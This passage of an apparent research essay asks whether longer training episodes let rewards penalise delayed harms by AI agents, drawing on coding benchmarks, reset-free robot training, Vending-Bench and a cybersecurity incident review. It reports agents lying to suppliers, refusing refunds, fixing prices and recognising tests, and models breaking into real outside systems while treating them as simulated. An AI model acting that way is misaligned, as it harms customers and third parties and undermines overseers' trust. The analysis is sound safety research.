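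This gives some reason for optimism about delayed harms. A model trained on a lot of text about lost data has already learned why companies keep backups, and a few penalties might be enough to make it act on this. But the essay assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want. If a late harm has only a small effect on the score, most of the information in the reward will be about other things.

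### Starting with shorter episodes

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, trained an agent whose early mistakes can do lasting damage. The agent reads a long conversation, divided into sessions, and keeps notes that it can add to, change or delete. At the end, a separate model uses the notes to answer questions about the conversation, and the agent's reward depends mainly on how well those answers match the correct ones. A careless deletion in session 5 may have no effect until a question needs the missing note.

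A 7-billion-parameter model trained directly on 32 sessions reached a peak score of 0.47 out of 1 on conversations held back from training, then fell to 0.27. The share of necessary evidence missing from its notes rose from under 10% to over 70%. A second run used the same amount of computation but trained the model in stages of 8, 16 and 32 sessions, starting each stage from the best version of the previous one. The model's score then settled at about 0.50, with less than 7% of the evidence missing.

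Yan and colleagues explain that early errors spread through later sessions, making it harder to tell which action was at fault. By session 20, every rollout has different notes, so one may do better than another because of something it wrote in session 2. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also restore a saved set of notes, run the next session several times from those notes and compare the results. Removing these extra runs and their training signal lowered the final score from 0.50 to 0.47, while removing the stages lowered it to 0.24.

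Yan and colleagues' method credits each session according to the questions whose evidence came from that session, so it can penalize the wrong session for a delayed harm. If the agent records a fact in session 3 and deletes it in session 20, the wrong answer counts against session 3. The extra runs of session 20 don't correct this, because they are scored only on questions about facts from session 20. A similar method on a server would count the loss of backups against the day the agent made them. The agent still learned to keep most of the notes it needed, although Yan and colleagues trained it on only two conversations.

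Other developers lengthen episodes gradually for similar reasons. Liu and colleagues raised KLong's time limit in stages partly because rewards were sparse and credit assignment was unstable. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent that starts training with a low limit on tool calls and works up to 75 turns. Early in training, extra turns mostly prolonged attempts that would have failed anyway.

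Developers may have little reason to keep lengthening episodes until slow harms appear. Kim and colleagues found that models trained on shortened tasks also did better on the longer versions, so a developer who mainly wants an agent to finish long tasks may prefer short episodes. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that on two tool-use benchmarks, allowing more steps stopped increasing the reward after a certain point, while the cost of each training step kept rising in proportion. A developer who stops at that point saves money without lowering the benchmark reward, even if most of the delayed harm would have come later.

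## Do agents trained on unbroken sequences of tasks take care of the later ones?

When several tasks share a persistent environment, an agent's mistakes in one can lower its reward in the next. Agents could learn more from this if they now cause many problems for later tasks, and if single-task rewards don't already penalize most of those problems. The best evidence comes from software, because researchers can run the same task on two versions of the same code.

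### What agents leave for the next task

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. They rebuilt 100 short stretches of history from 50 real Python projects. Each stretch has three changes that the original developers made in order, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. Each change comes with an instruction for the agent and a set of tests that the agent never sees. The researchers also replayed the developers' own changes and kept only the stretches in which earlier tests still passed, apart from a few tests that a developer had deliberately made obsolete, so if an earlier test fails after an agent's work, the agent's code must be responsible.

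The agent does the second and third tasks twice. One run starts from the code as the developers left it, and the other starts from the code the agent wrote in the earlier tasks. Everything else is the same. Each task begins in a fresh session, so the agent remembers nothing of its earlier work. The difference in success rate between the two runs measures how much worse the agent does when it builds on its own changes.

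Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall gap. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

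The gap grows to 14.0 points if agents also have to keep all the earlier tests passing. By that standard, they succeeded 33.6% of the time on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own. The best combination got through all three tasks without a failure in only 24% of sequences.

### How much of this a one-task reward would catch

Nearly all of the drop in success comes from runs in which some tests were already failing when the agent began. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's earlier code failed at least one earlier test. Only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% for the same tasks on the developers' code. Part of that gap comes from the definition of success, which required the agent to repair a failure it hadn't been told about. But the agent was also 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task itself.

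One of the projects is a program that reads files listing changes to code. The first task was to let the program read such a list from a piece of text. The agent's version dropped the line endings and failed the hidden tests. The next task asked for a similar feature elsewhere, and the agent found its own faulty code, copied the approach and failed again. When it started that second task from the developers' code instead, it copied their approach and passed.

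In the remaining 647 pairs, where the agent's code passed every earlier test, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents succeeded in 56.6% of these tasks when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers'. A few tasks might have been easier because the agent had already done the work by accident, but removing those made almost no difference.

A reward for the first task would already penalise many of these failures in training. An agent's code fails the earlier tests at the start of the second task only if the agent failed the first task, and a grader with the same tests would have given that attempt a 0. Across both later tasks, 28% of the inherited failures followed an attempt in which the agent produced no valid change. Putting the second task in the same episode would penalise such failures again but would not reveal a new kind of mistake.

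However, a one-task reward could easily miss another kind of damage. Starting from the developers' code, which passes all earlier tests, agents completed about 46% of the later tasks but only 33.6% without breaking an earlier test. So about a quarter of the changes that completed the new task also broke something from an earlier one. A grader that checks only the new feature would give those changes full marks. The agent's developer can fix this without a longer episode by also running the earlier tests and treating a broken test as a proxy for the trouble it would cause later.

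Even the earlier tests fail to detect some damage. In another project, a scheduling library, the agent had to replace a function that no longer exists in Python 3. The developer had defined a substitute once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the project contained newer code that relied on the developer's substitute, and eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version.

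A sequence of three tasks exposed a weakness that the first two sets of tests had missed. Careless work is only partly to blame, because the people who wrote the newer code were building on the developer's version. If they had been building on the agent's, they would have noticed the missing function immediately and written something else.

### Does code that passes its tests still cause trouble?

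If SWE-Maintain is right that code causes no measurable trouble once it passes the earlier tests, coding agents could learn most of what unbroken sequences offer from a better set of tests. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion.

They started with 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. For each one, they emptied the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the rewrite only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the benchmark's task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once on the human code and once on the rewrite. Both versions pass the same tests at the start, so failing tests can't explain any difference in the results.

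The agent did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The biggest drop was 13.1 points, for the model GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks that involve many files. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In 454 cases only one of the two runs succeeded, and in 64% of those it was the run on human code.

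Patel and colleagues looked for features that predicted which run would succeed. Changes the agent had made to how the code checks its inputs or handles errors helped predict this, but standard measures of the rewritten code's complexity did not. For example, a human's function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty result. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the run on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. All the features together still explained little of the variation, and an AI judge traced the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

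The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, Pan and colleagues estimated that agents were 1.4 percentage points less likely to complete the new task itself, with a confidence interval from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.1-point gain. That interval includes a drop about as large as the average drop for bug fixes in the other study.

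Harm to later tasks would also be easier to find in the experiments by Patel and colleagues, where the second task always concerns code that the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks have nothing to do with the earlier ones, and half of the developers' changes were 17 lines or shorter. SWE-Maintain used newer models than Patel and colleagues, who tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two open models.

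Both studies may also give human code an unfair advantage. Developers wrote most of the later tests for a project that contained the human version, so a test may check for the particular error that the human's function raises. An agent's version that raises a different but equally sensible error would then fail the test. This would look like a maintenance problem, but it might never arise in a project developed around the agent's code.

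*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger tasks, averaging 570 lines of code, that build on one another in seven open-source projects. The best model scored 38% on these sequences, although models score over 80% on isolated tasks. Agents added features steadily but couldn't stop old ones from breaking, and errors built up faster than the agents repaired them. This supports Pan and colleagues' view that failures are what accumulate. But *SWE-Milestone* didn't also run the same tasks starting from the developers' code, so the drop from over 80% to 38% combines the effect of inherited mistakes with the difficulty of the tasks.

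Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for a much larger comparison, based on a pool of 628,000 issue reports, in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They expect low-quality code to build up faster across releases when agents write the code. They intend to measure quality with automated tools that score features such as complexity and duplication. Neither of the two paired studies found that such scores predicted when agents' code would make the next task fail, so a difference in scores might not mean the code is harder to maintain.

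### What an unbroken sequence could teach

None of these studies trained an agent. In training, carrying the environment over from one task to the next may not be enough to teach an agent to look after it. Suppose the agent on the server deletes the backups in its first task, and its fourth task is to restore a lost invoice. If the developer rewards each task separately, the agent might learn only to cope with missing backups, such as by searching old emails for a copy of the invoice. To discourage the deletion, the developer has to include the result of the fourth task in the credit for the first, as in the Connect the Dots experiments by Chen and colleagues.

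An agent could also do better on later tasks just because it remembers more. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* describes reinforcement learning on linked sessions in which the agent keeps notes in files. In one example from the 2026 paper, the agent makes six purchases for the same customer. The customer chooses a black phone case in the first, and the agent has to use that preference to pick a curtain in the fourth. An agent without notes would probably fail, but no mistake in the first session can make the right curtain unavailable.

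An agent that does better on later tasks after training on sequences may be leaving things in a better state, coping better with the state it finds, or remembering more. Only the first reduces the harm its work does to whoever comes next.

### Robots that learn to undo their work

Robotics researchers met this problem early, because somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, or sets of learned behaviour, for each simulated robot. One policy tried to do the task, while the other was rewarded separately for returning everything to its starting state.

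The second policy could also stop the first. While learning to reset, it estimated how much reset reward it could expect after any given action. Before each step of the task, the system applied a simple rule:

allow the action only if expected reset reward > threshold

If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, the expected reward is the probability that the robot can undo its next action. When that probability was too low, the system blocked the action and switched to the reset policy.

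In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a robot puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. Compared with ordinary training, a simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended up with a much higher reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tried unbroken training with no resets and no reset policy. The task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Once the robot caught the ball, it could collect the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it did not practise catching or learn to do it from the starting position. The caution in the other experiments came from the separate reward for undoing things, not from unbroken training.

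On the server, a similar system might learn that deleted backups can't be restored, and block the deletion in minute twenty instead of waiting three weeks for a disk to fail. But the rule measures whether an action is reversible, not whether it does harm. It would block the agent from sending an invoice, which the company may want it to do. It could also allow the agent to show customers the wrong price for an hour, because changing the price back is easy.

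Later researchers often gave the reset policy other goals. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) mentions methods in which the policy steers the robot toward unfamiliar states or states from human demonstrations. Those goals give the robot more useful practice, but they don't reward it for leaving things as it found them.

### Modern robot models with fewer resets

*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied the question using two large pre-trained models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the simulation, the robot moves objects onto plates and other surfaces, with 80 steps for each task. Ordinary training resets the scene after every task. The researchers compared this with resetting it after every 4 or every 32 tasks, so that between resets, each new task started with the objects where the robot had left them.

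Success rates fell sharply as resets became rarer:

| Scene resets after | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 65% | 65% |
| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

The robot scattered the objects and eventually pushed some of them off the table or out of reach. After that, it could not complete tasks involving those objects, so it got no reward and had nothing to learn from until the next reset. A software agent could get stuck similarly if every later task needed backups it had already deleted.

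The robot scattered the objects even though, in principle, it had a reason to keep them within reach. The training objective adds up rewards across tasks with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward one task later keeps about 45% of its weight, a reward four tasks later about 4%, and a reward 32 tasks later practically nothing.

Several changes to the training helped. Moving the robot's arm back to its usual starting position between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 points with a reset every 4 tasks, and by 10 points with a reset every 32. Starting with frequent resets and then making them rarer raised the rate from 14% to 40% in the harder setting. The biggest improvement, from 14% to 64%, came from an automatic check between tasks that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or was out of reach.

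That check makes learning possible by removing the consequence that might have taught the robot to be careful. If the robot knocks a cup off the table, the next task starts with the cup back in place. A software developer could do the same by restoring a server whenever an agent broke it beyond repair. The agent would then learn more from its later tasks, but the damage would no longer make them harder.

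Wu and colleagues also tested a learned reset based on the 2017 method, in which the robot alternates between its task and putting the object back on the table. It did no better than a plain reset every 32 tasks. They explain that putting objects back is as hard to learn as the original task, and the robot can still knock things out of reach while practising. In describing this version, they don't mention blocking risky actions, which is how Eysenbach and colleagues had kept the robot out of states it couldn't recover from.

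Training with fewer resets did improve performance on later tasks. The researchers trained models with a reset either after every task or after every four, using the same number of steps, and then tested them on sequences of four tasks in crowded scenes. On the first task, the two kinds of training gave similar results. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained with fewer resets and 26% when trained with a reset after every task. For SpatialVLA, the rates were 33% and 18%. By the fourth task, training with fewer resets nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's. The pattern was similar for sequences the models had not seen in training.

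This is good evidence that training on unbroken sequences improves performance on later tasks, but it does not show that the robots became tidier. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models got used to untidy scenes, and one of their other tests supports this. They gave the robot a single task in a scene where objects touched or overlapped. SpatialVLA succeeded 64.3% of the time after training with fewer resets and 55.2% after ordinary training. The robot had not made that mess, so leaving things tidier could not have helped it.

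Getting used to a mess may not explain the whole gain, because the advantage was larger on the second task of a sequence than on the first. The robot might also have left the objects in more convenient places. Wu and colleagues don't report how many objects each version of the model knocked out of place, so we can't tell from their results whether it did.

### Sequences of office and coding tasks

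For language-model agents, the most direct attempt so far to answer this question is *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026). According to Voss's *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026), *No Reset* turns the benchmarks Gaia2 and SWE-Bench Pro into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, notes, files and earlier actions all carry over. Voss reports that agents that did well on separate tasks were less reliable on these sequences. Training on whole sequences made them more reliable, and the improvement extended to a different kind of task without further training. Voss doesn't say how large either effect was.

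The transfer makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned facts about one environment. But several general habits could transfer, such as keeping better notes, ignoring old parts of the conversation, or checking the state of a file before relying on it. An agent could have all of these habits and still leave broken files behind.

Checking earlier work may be particularly important. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) describes tests in which agents analyse data over many rounds of requests. Agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request in the late rounds than in the early ones, apparently because they relied on what they had already built instead of looking again. Resetting the environment once, partway through a run, helped agents that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well. Training on sequences of tasks could therefore improve results simply by teaching agents to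 check their earlier work before using it.

Earlier tasks can also help with later ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents on the same research tasks with and without the state from earlier tasks. On average, all five reached good solutions sooner with that state, although the size of the advantage varied a lot between agents and types of task. An agent trained on sequences might be getting better at using this kind of help.

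Research on reinforcement learning more broadly has similar gaps. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews test environments that run without resets. One is Jelly Bean World, a simulated world for agents that never stop learning. The review notes that experiments there haven't isolated credit assignment over long delays.

### An experiment that would tell care from coping

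The comparison in SWE-Maintain could be adapted to answer the question. A researcher would take one model and train three versions of it on the same tasks, with the same amount of computation:

| Version | Between tasks | Credit for a task includes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The environment resets | That task's reward |
| B | Changes stay in place | That task's reward |
| C | Changes stay in place | That task's reward and the rewards for later tasks |

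Each task would start in a fresh session without notes, so memory could not affect the results. Version B would practice working in its own mess but would have no incentive to avoid making one. Version C would have both the practice and the incentive.

After training, each version would do the first task in a new project. A separate agent, the same one every time, would then do the second task on each of the results. Any difference in its success rate would have to come from the state in which it found the project:

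care = helper's success after C − helper's success after B

To measure coping, the researcher would reverse the order. The separate agent would do the first task, and versions A and B would continue from identical copies of its work:

coping = B's success after the helper − A's success after the helper

Repeating the tests with notes allowed would show how much memory adds. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison, in which the environment persists in both conditions but the agent's memory persists in only one. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compares agents that keep their state with agents that start afresh each time. But both test agents that are already trained, and neither varies whether training credits the first task for results on later ones.

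Version C might also leave better projects because it is better at the first task. The researcher could easily mistake this for care, since much of the harm in SWE-Maintain came from failed first tasks. The fairest comparison would use only projects in which both B and C passed all the first task's tests. The researcher could also include tempting shortcuts, such as deleting a folder of backups that takes up exactly the space the agent needs, and count how often each version takes them.

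The effect might be small, so the experiment would need to be fairly large. With 1,996 pairs, Pan and colleagues could measure their 14-point gap to within about 2 points. A comparison of two versions on the same benchmark would have only 200 later tasks, so the researcher would probably need to run each task many times or add more projects.

The separate agent should also take over after the final task of a sequence, to check whether version C has learned to be careful only when it has more tasks to do.

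## Which costs stay outside the reward however long the episode lasts?

When a project persists from task to task, an agent can lose reward for damage it did to that project earlier. Other harms stay out of the reward even if the episode lasts a year. They include effects that the grader doesn't count, small harms spread over many people, effects on people and systems that the environment doesn't include, and harms too rare to occur during training. Vending-Bench is a useful test case because its simulated year is long enough for most business mistakes to harm whoever made them.

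### A simulated year with money as the score

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives each agent $500 and tells it that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Vending-Bench is a test, not a training environment, so its results can only suggest what training on this score would teach.

The score in Andon Labs' vending simulation gives agents little reason to pay refunds. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in six runs of a competitive version, where several models run machines side by side, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. That fits Andon Labs' description of the simulation, which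 lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as influences on sales, but not how the business has treated earlier customers. Claude World reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed unpaid refunds among its successes in an end-of-year review because they had saved it hundreds of dollars. A second simulated year would probably have added to those savings.

Training on this score would discourage refunds weakly but steadily. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, roughly 1% of the $9,619 it averaged when running a business alone, and its final balance varied by more than $1,000 between runs. Sol also won the competition despite paying refunds. But over enough rollouts, those in which the agent ignored customers would score slightly higher on average, and nothing in the score would favor refunds.

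*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 got a lower price by lying to a supplier. It was paying its current supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. A real wholesaler might eventually find out and stop offering discounts, but Andon Labs doesn't describe any supplier doing so.

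The same post gives average balances for five models that ran the business alone, and describes how they behaved in those runs and in competition:

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
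| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

GPT-6 Astra, the only model that never lied, made the most money, so an agent doesn't need to lie to do well. But the models also differ in skill, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have made more by lying.

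Agents in the simulation did bear a cost for some of their conduct towards rivals. The Ukrainian news article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which every model bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 later matched the lower price, which took away Sol's advantage, and Sol complained to the simulated management. Management sent the same automatic reply to every complaint and never stepped in.

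Agents also lost their own money by being gullible. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, and in one run spent over $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". A year was long enough for the agent to bear the cost of its bad purchases and part of the cost of a broken agreement, because rivals could respond by cutting their own prices. Customers who didn't get a refund seem to have had no comparable way to retaliate.

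### Small losses for many customers

Opus 4.8 also agreed with rivals to fix prices, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, or 68 cents on a $2 drink. If customers bought 3,000 drinks at the higher price, they would overpay by about $2,040 in total, but few people would write a complaint about 68 cents.

The higher price lowers the agent's score only by reducing the number of people who buy. The extra money that the remaining customers pay goes to the agent, so the harm to them raises its reward. A longer episode makes this worse by giving the cartel more time to collect. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in Andon Labs' other internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

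A system that relies on complaints can easily miss small losses spread across many people, because each person decides whether to complain based on their own loss, not the total. Suppose the company that lost its invoices has 2,000 customers, and each spends ten minutes looking for proof of payment. Together they lose about 333 hours, yet perhaps nobody contacts the company that trained the agent. To count such losses, the grader would have to measure them directly. It could do this for a cartel in a simulated market, because the designers wrote the rules for demand and can calculate what prices would have been without the cartel. In a real market, economists have to estimate those prices, and they often disagree.

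### People and systems that the environment lacks

In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use apps on cloud-hosted Android instances, which stand in for physical phones. A full reset takes several minutes, so the researchers do one only occasionally. Otherwise, the system just returns to the home screen between episodes, so files and clipboard contents can carry over from one episode to the next.

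Some actions have effects outside the phone. The researchers give the example of social media posts, which resetting the phone can't undo. They see an advantage in this, since an agent that trains with leftover and irreversible changes should cope better with real apps. That may well be true, but it is a benefit to the agent's own performance. If an agent posts a false rumour about a local shop, it might come across the post again in a later episode, but it won't encounter the shop's loss of customers, however many episodes follow, because the environment includes only the phone.

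An AI judge sets the reward in this system based on the instruction and the agent's screenshots and actions. The judge agreed with human labels on about 90% of 296 recorded runs. But both the judge and the human labellers were assessing whether the agent had completed the task, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge would detect harm to a third party.

Beechey and colleagues include one kind of side effect in the reward. Four of the eight training tasks end with a phase in which the agent has to restore the phone to a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created. The agent got better at this during training without getting worse at the main task. This is an easy way to teach an agent to clean up after itself, if the designers know what needs cleaning up. The agent could also delete a post in this phase, but that wouldn't undo the post's effect on people who had already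 read it.

### When an agent misjudges where its environment ends

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which developers were wrong about which systems an agent could reach, something they usually assume they know. Anthropic had given Claude models security exercises that involved finding a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. It told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations.

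The models made different mistakes about what was real:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet.
- Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one.

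Anthropic repeated parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

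These were tests, so the outcome did not go into training, but a reward could favour the same mistake. An agent will lose reward if it holds back because it mistakes a simulation for the real world. If it mistakes the real world for a simulation and goes ahead, it may finish its task and get full marks while harming people the grader has no information about. In ordinary training, the belief that nobody outside can get hurt is also nearly always correct. In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. They were, but the same reasoning could do real damage on an open internet connection.

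Anthropic's investigation gives only limited support to this explanation. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but these examples did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly encouraging it. The company did not find a single root cause.

More time didn't reliably correct the mistake. The research model eventually identified its surroundings as real and stopped at once, but it had already entered other people's accounts. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

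Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated, and it has since tightened them. Isolation is a sensible precaution, but like Cursor's traffic filter, it also keeps harm to outsiders out of the reward. It won't always be an option once companies deploy agents, or even in every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

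### Harms too rare to appear in training

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three of the four known incidents. These three involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, and found nothing else as serious.

A developer is unlikely to see something that rare by chance. Alibaba's flagship training run used about 25,000 rollouts. If a harm occurs in one rollout in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once is

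1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^25,000 ≈ 2.5%

If companies then ran the trained agent a million times a day, they could expect the harm about once a day.

For accidents that strike at a constant rate, the expected number during training depends on the total hours across all rollouts, so longer episodes don't raise it unless they add to that total. Suppose a server's disk has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the agent deletes the backups at the start of every rollout. Over 25,000 rollouts of two hours each, the environment runs for 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, and the expected number of disk failures is 0.057. If a developer instead divided the same 50,000 hours into 694 rollouts of 72 hours, the expected number would still be 0.057.

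A harm can also be rare only because the situation that leads to it is rare. When Anthropic recreated the situation Mythos 5 had been in, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A developer who knows about such a situation can put it in every training batch. But Anthropic had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of reality and simulation and no permitted solution, so it had no reason to expect this situation.

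### What richer simulations and live use can add

Simulation designers can easily make several of these costs affect the reward. Simulated customers could stop buying from a business that refuses refunds, or a simulated bank could take the money back. The disk could fail in one episode out of ten. Even the possibility of a penalty can change an agent's behavior. In one run, Opus 4.8 rejected price fixing as probably against the rules.

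Designers can also learn what to simulate from the real world. Andon Labs runs real vending machines, and drew on that experience when it added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and unhappy customers to Vending-Bench 2. Harms to customers, suppliers and rivals are good candidates to simulate because designers know who these people are and roughly how they react. Harms to bystanders are harder to include because designers first have to think of who else might be affected.

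Even in a detailed simulation, an agent may suspect that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and remembered details of the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. An agent that loses reward for ignoring such a complaint might learn to be considerate or learn what examiners look for.

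Live use avoids that problem because the customers are real, and they can react in ways no designer predicted. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines with more than 500 human users and over $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Cursor's live training of its coding agent also includes users' reactions. In both cases, the people who can respond are mostly those who deal with the agent directly.

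In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models run whole businesses based on their own ideas and compete for profit in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The 15 businesses made only 12 sales between them, far too few to learn much about how agents treat customers.

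Andon Labs also banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds. Those rules protect the public, but they also prevent a live test from measuring how much harm such messages or difficult refunds might cause.

### Why developers can't freely train on real harms

An agent learns from a penalty only if it sometimes causes the harm, and in live use each example harms someone. In the earlier calculation, it took about 400 rollouts, half of them taking the action, to detect that an action lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If the action were deleting backups, about 200 real companies would have to lose theirs. Users might agree to some risk in return for a better product, but the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package were not given that choice.

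Real events are also hard to train on because training relies on comparing several attempts at the same task. A developer can start 16 copies of an agent on identical simulated servers and see which copies do better. But if a real company loses customers after an agent's mistake, nobody can rerun the month without the mistake to find out whether they would have left anyway.

Developers can recreate a past harm in a simulation, as Anthropic did for testing. The company also found that adding more alignment environments to its training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In the recreated incident, though, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic is cautious about using the result to draw conclusions about their behaviour in the real world.

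Someone also has to notice the harm before anyone can recreate it. The fourth incident took place in January 2026. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators.

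## Do the delays before harm grow faster than training episodes?

If harms take an average of eight hours to appear, lengthening an episode from 8 hours to 72 raises the share that appears before scoring from 37% to 89%. This calculation assumes that the average delay stays the same. But a developer who can train on three-day episodes probably has a more capable agent, and companies will probably give that agent bigger jobs. If mistakes in bigger jobs take longer to cause harm, some or all of the gain disappears.

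### Adding growing delays to the model

Suppose the mean delay grows as a power *b* of the episode length:

mean delay = starting delay × (episode length ÷ starting length)^*b*

If *b* is 0, the delay does not change with episode length. If *b* is 1, the delay doubles whenever the episode length doubles. If *b* is 0.5, the delay doubles whenever the episode length quadruples.

Suppose also that the environment contains every harm and the grader counts it, so that coverage is simply the share of harm that appears before scoring. Starting from an eight-hour episode and an eight-hour mean delay, coverage changes as follows:

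| *b* | 8-hour episode | 72-hour episode | 27-day episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 68% | 89% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 15% | 5% |

When episodes last 72 hours, the mean delay is 24 hours if *b* is 0.5 and nine days if *b* is 1.5. Longer episodes raise coverage only if *b* is below 1, and they lower it if *b* is above 1.

Even if *b* is low, lengthening episodes helps little when the delays are long to begin with. If *b* is 0.5 and the mean delay starts at 30 days, lengthening the episode from 8 hours to 72 raises coverage only from 0.6% to 1.6%. An episode would have to last almost 19 years to capture half of the harm.

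### Why delays might grow quickly

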